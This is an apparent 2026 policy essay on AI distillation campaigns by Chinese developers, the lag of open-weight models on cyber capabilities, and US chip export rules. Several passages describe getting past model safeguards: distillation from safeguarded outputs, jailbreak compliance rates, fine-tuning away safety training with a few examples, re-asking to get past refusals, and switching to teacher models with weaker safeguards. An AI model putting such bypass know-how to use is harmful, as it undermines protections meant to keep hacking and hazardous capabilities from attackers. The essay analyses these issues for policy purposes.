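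Distillation can clearly transfer ability, but that doesn't show how much of China's progress depends on it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Counting exchanges can't settle the matter, because 1,000 good examples may improve a model more than a million poor ones. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models. Only the Chinese developers could run that test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

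### Dangerous skills and a teacher that refuses

If a hosted model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain no exploits for a rival model to learn from. If distillation transferred only the tasks in the collected answers, a provider could let rivals copy its model's ordinary coding ability without passing on its hacking ability.

Anthropic reports that distilled models in its experiments gained dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which a student model can apply to any subject. Anthropic doesn't say in the report how large the gains were.

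*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa and colleagues, January 2026) measured the effect of distillation in one field, the making of hazardous chemicals. The researchers trained open-weight models on harmless answers from well-protected leading models. This closed about 40 per cent of the gap in ability between the original open-weight models and an unrestricted leading model. If the original model scored 20 and the unrestricted model 70, for example, the trained model would score about 40. The gain was larger when the answers came from more capable models and when the training used more answers.

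Refusals therefore reduce the transfer of dangerous skills but do not stop it. The remaining 60 per cent may still matter, because a partly correct recipe can fail completely. Written tests also can't measure whether someone could do the work in a laboratory.

Z.ai's behaviour suggests that refusals make a practical difference. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect answers that would improve the model's hacking skills, starting with Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results and Z.ai gave up on it. Z.ai's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Z.ai evidently thought that general reasoning alone would not give its model the skills it wanted. But it could still seek those skills from other models, so Fable's safeguards protected only the skills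 that Fable had and the other two models lacked.

A student may also comply with dangerous requests that its teacher would refuse. Training on a hosted model's answers doesn't copy the classifiers that help to protect the hosted model. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The test doesn't show that distillation caused this weakness, since DeepSeek could have added stronger safeguards of its own.

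### Late releases in November 2026

Regional bans did not prevent any of these campaigns; every company in the table was already barred from Claude. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added defences aimed specifically at distillation. They searched for coordinated accounts, blocked suspicious requests and made it harder to obtain a model's reasoning. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests covered only methods OpenAI thought to try, so they don't show how well the newer model would resist others.

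The best evidence that these defences slowed anyone is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, its next leading model, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. At the time, Z.ai hoped to finish the model by the end of the year.

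Someone familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot had begun distilling models from those two companies instead. Reuters's source said the companies' latest models had made them attractive substitutes. If so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences only delayed Moonshot while it switched and denied it whatever it could not learn from the Google and Meta models. To stop this kind of distillation, every American company with a good enough model would have to defend it about equally well.

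The effect of the defences is hard to separate from that of chip controls, because both could delay the same releases. On 19 November, a week before the Reuters report, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The person who spoke about GLM-5.5 said the rule could delay that model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, which would put the release of its next model, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. This is the longest of the reported delays, but it is a forecast about the effect of losing chips, not of the distillation defences.

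KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report, adds that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. It also notes that all the information about the delays comes from insiders, none of whom spoke under their own names. Employees of a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame foreign restrictions for the company's own problems, and American officials who read the report have a reason to believe them.

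The delay could also have ordinary causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. Training a much larger model takes more chips and often brings new technical problems, so Z.ai might have missed its date even with unrestricted access to Claude.

On the public evidence, the distillation defences probably delayed Z.ai's planned release by a few weeks. The release had already slipped by one or two months, from November to the end of the year, before any further delay from the chip rule, and the source attributed only part of that slip to the defences. The slip is therefore a rough upper limit on the delay they caused. Even this limit is uncertain, because overseas data centres may have begun turning Chinese customers away before the rule took effect.

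Future releases could be a better test. Z.ai has begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips, so it should depend less on foreign computing than Moonshot, while both companies face the same distillation defences. If Z.ai soon returns to its usual pace and Moonshot stays slow, chips are the more likely cause. If both stay slow, the defences become a more convincing explanation, though two companies are too few to be sure.

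### Answers already collected

Alibaba, Moonshot and the others still have the answers they saved before the defences improved, and they can reuse them to train each new model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was what attracted developers short of computing power, since they could use the answer to one expensive request to an American model repeatedly. Anthropic also reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on exchanges it had bought from outside data vendors. A provider that closes an account can't tell how many copies of its answers already exist.

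Saved answers become less useful over time for competing with the newest models, because they reflect what the teacher model could do when it wrote them. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A developer that lost access for a year would fall behind the newest models. But a fixed skill, such as finding one kind of software flaw, stays useful for as long as people run software with that flaw. Cutting off distillation is therefore better suited to preserving a commercial or military lead than to keeping a particular dangerous skill from spreading.

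In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they both tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. The estimate doesn't separate out the effect of disrupting distillation. Anthropic also argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are, because observers credit Chinese developers with progress those developers took from American models.

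### The US government's response

The US government has so far relied on warnings and talks. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

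Reuters notes that distillation itself is not illegal. The contract terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, but an American company would find such terms hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

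Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with other evidence. It says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only in late September 2025. It also says that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its own report, published the same month, Anthropic says the campaigns it had attributed were aimed at its Opus models, and it mentions Fable only in connection with Z.ai. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. But the date errors are a reason for caution about the broader claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, which the advisory supports mainly by citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

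The agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts, which would help against developers that move from one provider to another. They also recommend subtly changing the answers to suspected distillation requests so that the answers are less useful for training. This could harm customers whom the provider suspects by mistake. Unlike a company that loses its account, they may not realize that they need another model, and a software team may build the slightly worse answers into its product.

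Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an agent is going wrong. The reasoning is an imperfect guide to what the agent will do, but it often contains the earliest sign of trouble. Without it, a customer may notice a problem only after the agent has deleted something.

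## Open-weight models: how many months a cut-off can gain

Training a rival model on saved answers takes money, chips and skilled staff, but most people who lose access to a hosted model can wait until a developer publishes the weights of one that is just as good. The open-weight lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. This lag limits how long a cut-off can deny the capability to anyone able to run the published model.

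For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights under its own licence, TechInformed reports.

### Kimi K3 against closed models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability while the model was still available only as a hosted service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

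The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. Each task has stages, from crashing the program, through reading and changing its memory, to running any code the attacker likes. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then. But K3 did not reach the final stage on any task, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20.

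A model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 41 tasks, so the result doesn't prove that K3 could never write a full exploit. But the gap between 0 and 20 is much too large to be luck.

The second test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models got to step 28.5 on average, and the two strongest completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The evaluators also gave the models an initial foothold in the network.

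A success rate of one in ten is poor for a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry, but a criminal who tries 100 similar, badly defended networks would expect to get into about ten. K3's low success rate mostly means that the criminal has to pay for more attempts. The exploit result is a more serious obstacle, but only for attackers who need new exploits, and many use stolen passwords and unpatched software instead.

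The evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so the test compares K3 with versions of closed models that few attackers could obtain. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An ordinary user of Fable 5 would have had most of these requests passed to an older model, so for a user who was cut off, K3 may have been a closer substitute than the scores suggest.

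Open-weight models have improved since then. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested it on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One of these exploits would let an attacker copy files from the computer of anyone who merely visited a certain website.

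A published fix shows where the flaw is, so building an attack from it is easier than finding a new flaw. The test also differs from ExploitBench, so it can't show how much better GLM-5.3 is than K3. It does show that by October an open-weight model could produce a usable attack on a major browser for the price of a laptop.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually estimate the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first closed model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been available for 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

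The 64 days matter more for a cut-off because they show how long only closed models had that level of ability. The 93 days show how much time had passed by December since closed models first reached the best open-weight model's level.

The best-known estimate from the research group Epoch AI is of the second kind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index of cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). GLM-5.3's weights were public by September, so only closed models performed at GPT-5.4's level for up to about six months. Six months after GPT-5.5 came out, no open-weight model had reached its level. Six to seven months is therefore a reasonable working figure, though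 Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

AISI had measured a slightly shorter lag in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, including The Last Ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, which requires a long chain of correct steps, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

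Other estimates cover general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap on Epoch AI's general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 sets of test questions and separates published sets from private ones.

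| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Index of cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
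| Raschka, December 2026 | Index of general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Published questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between published and private questions is a reason to doubt the shorter estimates. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, but it may then do less well on an unfamiliar network. Whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability depends on the tests. The table seems to show that they are, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a February model in hacking and only a December one overall.

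There are few comparable figures for biology. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in the test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. These results don't show that the model could help someone succeed in a laboratory. If it could, a delay of a few months would probably help less than it would in hacking, because a software company can fix a flaw in days and a new vaccine takes far longer.

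### Months gained

Let L be the lag, a the age of the closed model on the day of the cut-off, and d the length of the cut-off. Against an actor able to run open weights, the cut-off gains at most

G = min(L − a, d)

or nothing, if L − a is negative. This is an upper limit because another route, such as a reseller, may be quicker.

If an equivalent open-weight model arrives 6.5 months after a model's release, the middle of Epoch AI's range, a government that cuts off the model after three months and never restores it gains at most 3.5 months. With AISI's range of four to seven months, the same cut-off gains between one and four months. With the 6.5-month lag, cutting off the model on its release day would gain up to 6.5 months, and waiting seven months would gain nothing.

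The June order came three days after Fable 5's release, so L − a was about 6.4 months. But the order could gain no more than d, which was only 18 days, or 19 if counted until Fable was back. It gained no time for the exploit in Amazon's report, because an open-weight model could already write that exploit.

If Lutnick had never lifted the order, it would have gained several months at most. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 4 November, 145 days after the order. On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which matched Fable 5 on the same index. The index measures general ability, and open-weight models may have taken longer to match the underlying model's hacking skills. A permanent order might also have slowed Moonshot a little by depriving it of Fable's answers.

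The condition "able to run open weights" excludes fewer people than it seems to. Woodward and Rogoyski give K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few criminals own that many chips, but the rest can rent them by the hour or pay a company that hosts the model. Such a company could monitor its customers, as Anthropic does, but criminals can choose one that doesn't.

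Someone who trusts only their own computer to run a model has to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best models' performance takes a year or less to reach consumer hardware. A permanent cut-off three months after release could therefore gain up to nine months against that person.

### What attackers were using in November 2026

Attackers don't always need the newest capability. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns frameworks that direct an AI model through an attack. Security testers originally developed these frameworks to check networks for weaknesses. Attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to the passage quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK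 cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. But the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks search for weaknesses quickly, exhaustively and cheaply, but they generate a lot of conspicuous network traffic, so defenders can detect them easily for now.

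For attacks like these, cutting off access to the newest American model gains almost nothing, because attackers already have models that are good enough. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resellers, so its report can't show which route matters more.

A supporter of cut-offs could instead argue from the same evidence that attackers may be using cheap models on familiar weaknesses because they can't get the best ones. This is plausible, and if it's true, restrictions on the strongest hacking models have been doing some good. That supports careful control of the few models that are well ahead, but it gives no reason to withdraw models whose abilities attackers can already download.

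### What could change the lag

Safeguards that survive retraining could let developers lengthen the lag only for dangerous skills, but current safeguards are easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 US cents, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Britain's AISI has found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can do the same to models whose developers tried to prevent it. In the 2026 tests, AISI hardly needed such methods, because when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

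Better methods would help only if the leading open-weight developers used them. Z.ai put "Emergent Cyber Capabilities" in the title of its GLM-5.3 announcement, which suggests it saw hacking skill as a selling point. Gomes would rather build controls into chips, so that a chip could prove what it was running. These controls would also restrain people who remove a model's safeguards, but for years people could still use existing chips that lack them.

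Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so rivals had much less chance to train on its answers. Six months later, the model's score of 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was still five points higher than GLM-5.3's. But withholding models also makes the published lag harder to interpret. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, so if American companies withhold their best models, the lag will appear to shrink even while their real lead grows.

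The best models may already be moving ahead again. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC reported on 1 December that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which has no deliberately planted flaw. How long open-weight models take to do the same will be a better measure of how far they trail the best models than their record on The Last Ones.

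Falling costs reduce the time a cut-off can gain. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training of the model behind GLM-5.2. If that is right, a developer can add a good deal of hacking skill in about two months without building a new model from scratch, and so could another group that had downloaded the earlier weights and knew how to train them. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models it tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much weaker, so extra attempts would use up part of the saving.

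It is unclear whether cutting off distillation would lengthen the lag much. Lawfare reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI has an interest in saying the opposite.

The largest change would come if Moonshot, Z.ai and their Chinese rivals stopped publishing weights, by choice or on Beijing's orders. The leading open-weight models would then be American. Ergo came out 175 days after the first closed model to reach its level, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. On those figures, the lag in general ability would rise from about two months to almost six. The Chinese developers would presumably still sell their models as hosted services, so a foreign user who had lost Claude could switch to one of them, but the developers could then monitor users and close accounts.

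American limits on Chinese models would do less. The US government could forbid American companies to host or use Kimi, but it couldn't delete the copies already in other countries. The ban would stop an American hospital's security team from using Kimi, but it wouldn't stop a hacking group. It might reduce Moonshot's income and slow its next release, which would be a small and uncertain gain.

### Whether to restrict open weights

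Restricting open weights would remove the main limit on what a cut-off can gain, so the same people often favour both policies. Their best argument for restricting open weights is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. In April 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread.

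The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought these warnings were exaggerated. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos. He expected that attacks would have increased as existing trouble sped up, but without a sudden break. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos and which had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

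Reports of critical software flaws then surged, in what some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. He no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for the expensive changes the software industry will have to make.

Lambert's test is weaker than it looks, because GLM-5.3 scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index and a month is a short time for harm to appear. Attackers need to build tools, choose targets and avoid detection, and victims may take months to notice an attack. The October surge doesn't prove the opposing view either, because it was a rise in reported flaws. People often report flaws so that they can be fixed, and closed models may have found many of these. The evidence so far rules out an immediate catastrophe from GLM-5.3,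 but it doesn't show what a stronger model would do.

Open weights also have benefits that a restriction would remove. AISI lists using a model without sending data to a provider, adapting it to special tasks, and doing some kinds of safety research, including AISI's own. Users can also rely on an open-weight model because no provider can change or withdraw their copy. Gomes adds that most countries can't train a leading model, so published weights are one of their few ways to have AI of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller states as a hedge against losing American ones, but warn that politics may threaten this hedge more than people assume.

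American AI companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations that depend on leading AI staying scarce, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Lawfare cites a single source close to the administration who claims that the leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The companies' commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence from people who don't sell closed models, such as AISI, though the security argument may still be right.

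As of October, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June that progress in open-weight models had made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. A few months of delay can be valuable to defenders who use the time.

But the United States can't get that delay by restricting its own open-weight developers. If the government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on 1 December, an attacker could have downloaded K3.1 Pro, which scored higher and had been public for almost four weeks. A restriction would lengthen the lag only if Chinese developers followed it too.

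A waiting period would be easier to agree on than a ban. Moonshot already releases its models in two stages. K3 and K3.1 Pro were both available only as hosted models at first, and Moonshot announced a deadline for releasing K3.1 Pro's weights on the day it launched the API (Willison, 2026). If the hosted stage lasted several months for models with strong hacking skills, software companies could use the hosted version to find and fix flaws before the weights came out. Attackers could use it too, so Moonshot would have to monitor it. K3 attempted attacks in the July tests, which suggests that Moonshot would also need much stronger safeguards first.

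## Relocation: overseas data centres, moved companies and the November 2026 rule

Chinese developers need chips to train new open-weight models, and the United States restricts sales of the best chips to China. Developers have partly avoided this restriction by using chips in other countries. Companies can also move their headquarters out of China, and researchers can leave a country whose rules keep them from their work.

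### Rented chips in Johor

The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia, at a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. A developer with this kind of arrangement sends its data and programs to Malaysia over the internet and downloads the finished weights, so the chips never enter China.

Renting computing power in this way was generally lawful, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip abroad. BIS's old opinions on remote use also covered computing power sold over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

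The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, explains that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including overseas subsidiaries. But Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. The opportunity arose when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the bureau took a year to publish its clarification.

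### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the rental route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented on it. The rule still controls the chips, but the need for a licence now depends on who will use them remotely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export.

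Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau, and the rule treats companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, the same way. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre can't avoid it by supplying Alibaba through an intermediary.

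The rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American chips remain controlled even inside a foreign-made product, however small their share of it. The munitions rules treated satellite parts the same way.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The law firm Perkins Coie used nearly the same conversion for the AI Diffusion Rule, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The new threshold is therefore about

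12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or fewer chips of a newer and faster kind.

With 760 H100s, a developer could train the student model from the earlier distillation example on 151 million saved answers in a little over two days. Training the same model from scratch on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3 would take about three and a half months. The threshold therefore allows distillation and the training of models on the scale of those from late 2024, but training a model as large as Kimi K3 would take far longer.

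Renting 700 chips in each of several data centres would not necessarily keep a company below the threshold, which applies to a single site or to "linked data centers" that share resources and work as a unit. Training one large model across several sites requires such links. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites, so BIS may still change them.

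The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents more than the threshold to Alibaba, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, so some Chinese customers may keep their access.

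Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets the reporting requirements.

None of this restricts a Chinese company's use of a hosted model. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote use but does not entirely reverse it. The rule made American regulations stricter about the chips that run AI models, but it also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the only entry written specifically for weights.

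### Gaps in enforcement

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. Someone would have to check what the chips were being used for, but a data centre's owner does not normally see its customers' programs.

Private companies must do most of the checking. Data centres have to find out who owns and controls their customers, including indirectly, which is hard for the same reasons as Anthropic's ownership checks. If a data centre serves a Chinese company without a licence through a service that predates the rule, it risks "future export restrictions". That threat matters a great deal to an operator that wants more Nvidia chips next year, but much less to one that already has all it needs.

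The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must also enforce a rule that it did not write. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen this happen with a BIS rule.

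Other measures against evasion also have gaps. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, on its Entity List in November. Chris McGuire, an export control specialist, said the listing had "ZERO effect" because it left out the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* reports that a broader rule, which would extend controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, is suspended until 10 January 2027.

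Rules about foreign data centres do not cover chips smuggled into China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached the country. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. The conversion is rough and the gigawatt figure comes from a single firm, but even a tenth as many chips would be enough to train large models.

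Even so, there are early signs that the rule is affecting the rental business. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud contracts delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Falling Chinese demand would explain the lower price, but so might the general slump in expectations for AI spending that autumn.

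### Manus in Singapore

Manus, a company with Chinese founders, launched an AI agent in March 2025 that could carry out tasks such as research and building websites. The agent ran partly on Claude. That summer the founders relocated the company, moving its headquarters to Singapore and cutting most of the staff in China. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy Manus.

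There is little public evidence on how the move changed Manus's access to American models. Manus was already using Claude before it left, so the move did not give it a new capability. It probably made that access more secure. Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule would have shut out a Singaporean company controlled by a Chinese one, but Manus belonged largely to its founders and international investors.

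The American chip rules apply a similar test. They treat Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese because its parent is in Hangzhou. A company that has really moved its headquarters and has no Chinese parent is not Chinese under them, even if all its engineers grew up in China. Companies that register in Singapore but leave their engineers in Beijing are harder to classify, because someone has to decide where the headquarters really is.

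Since November, moving to Singapore would be less useful for a company that wanted its own chips, because Singapore is one of the five countries for which exporters need a licence. An independent Manus would be subject to that requirement, but under Meta's ownership it could qualify for the exemption for American companies.

Moving to Singapore did not settle questions about Manus for either the US or the Chinese government. In 2025 the US Treasury questioned Benchmark, the American venture capital firm that had led an investment in Manus, about limits on funding Chinese AI. In January 2026, after the sale to Meta, China's Commerce Ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese law, including the rules on exporting technology. Beijing could still argue that engineers had developed the technology in China and that exporting it required permission.

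Whether a move like this defeats a cut-off depends on what the company keeps in China. If its engineers, customers and data are all elsewhere, a Singaporean business is using American models, and nothing has spread to the country the ban was aimed at. If the engineers stay in Beijing, the move is a more expensive form of disguised access. Manus looks closer to the first case, but one example isn't enough to tell which case is more common.

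### Foreign staff at American laboratories

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom had presumably helped to build the models.

A company may need a licence before it shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, which can count as a "deemed export". Training material from SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, explains that this can happen in a meeting, a phone call, an email or a tour of the building, or when the colleague is given access to a computer. Chip companies have long dealt with this by keeping some staff out of some projects.

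Doing the same in an AI laboratory would be harder, because staff use the model as well as build it. An engineer without access couldn't use the model to write code, test its safeguards or investigate a customer's complaint. The laboratory would have to sort its code, internal messages and test results by who may see them, then apply for licences for everyone else.

The number of people this would affect is uncertain. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo that found more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. It adds that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals prevents most of the laboratories' engineers from using their employers' best models.

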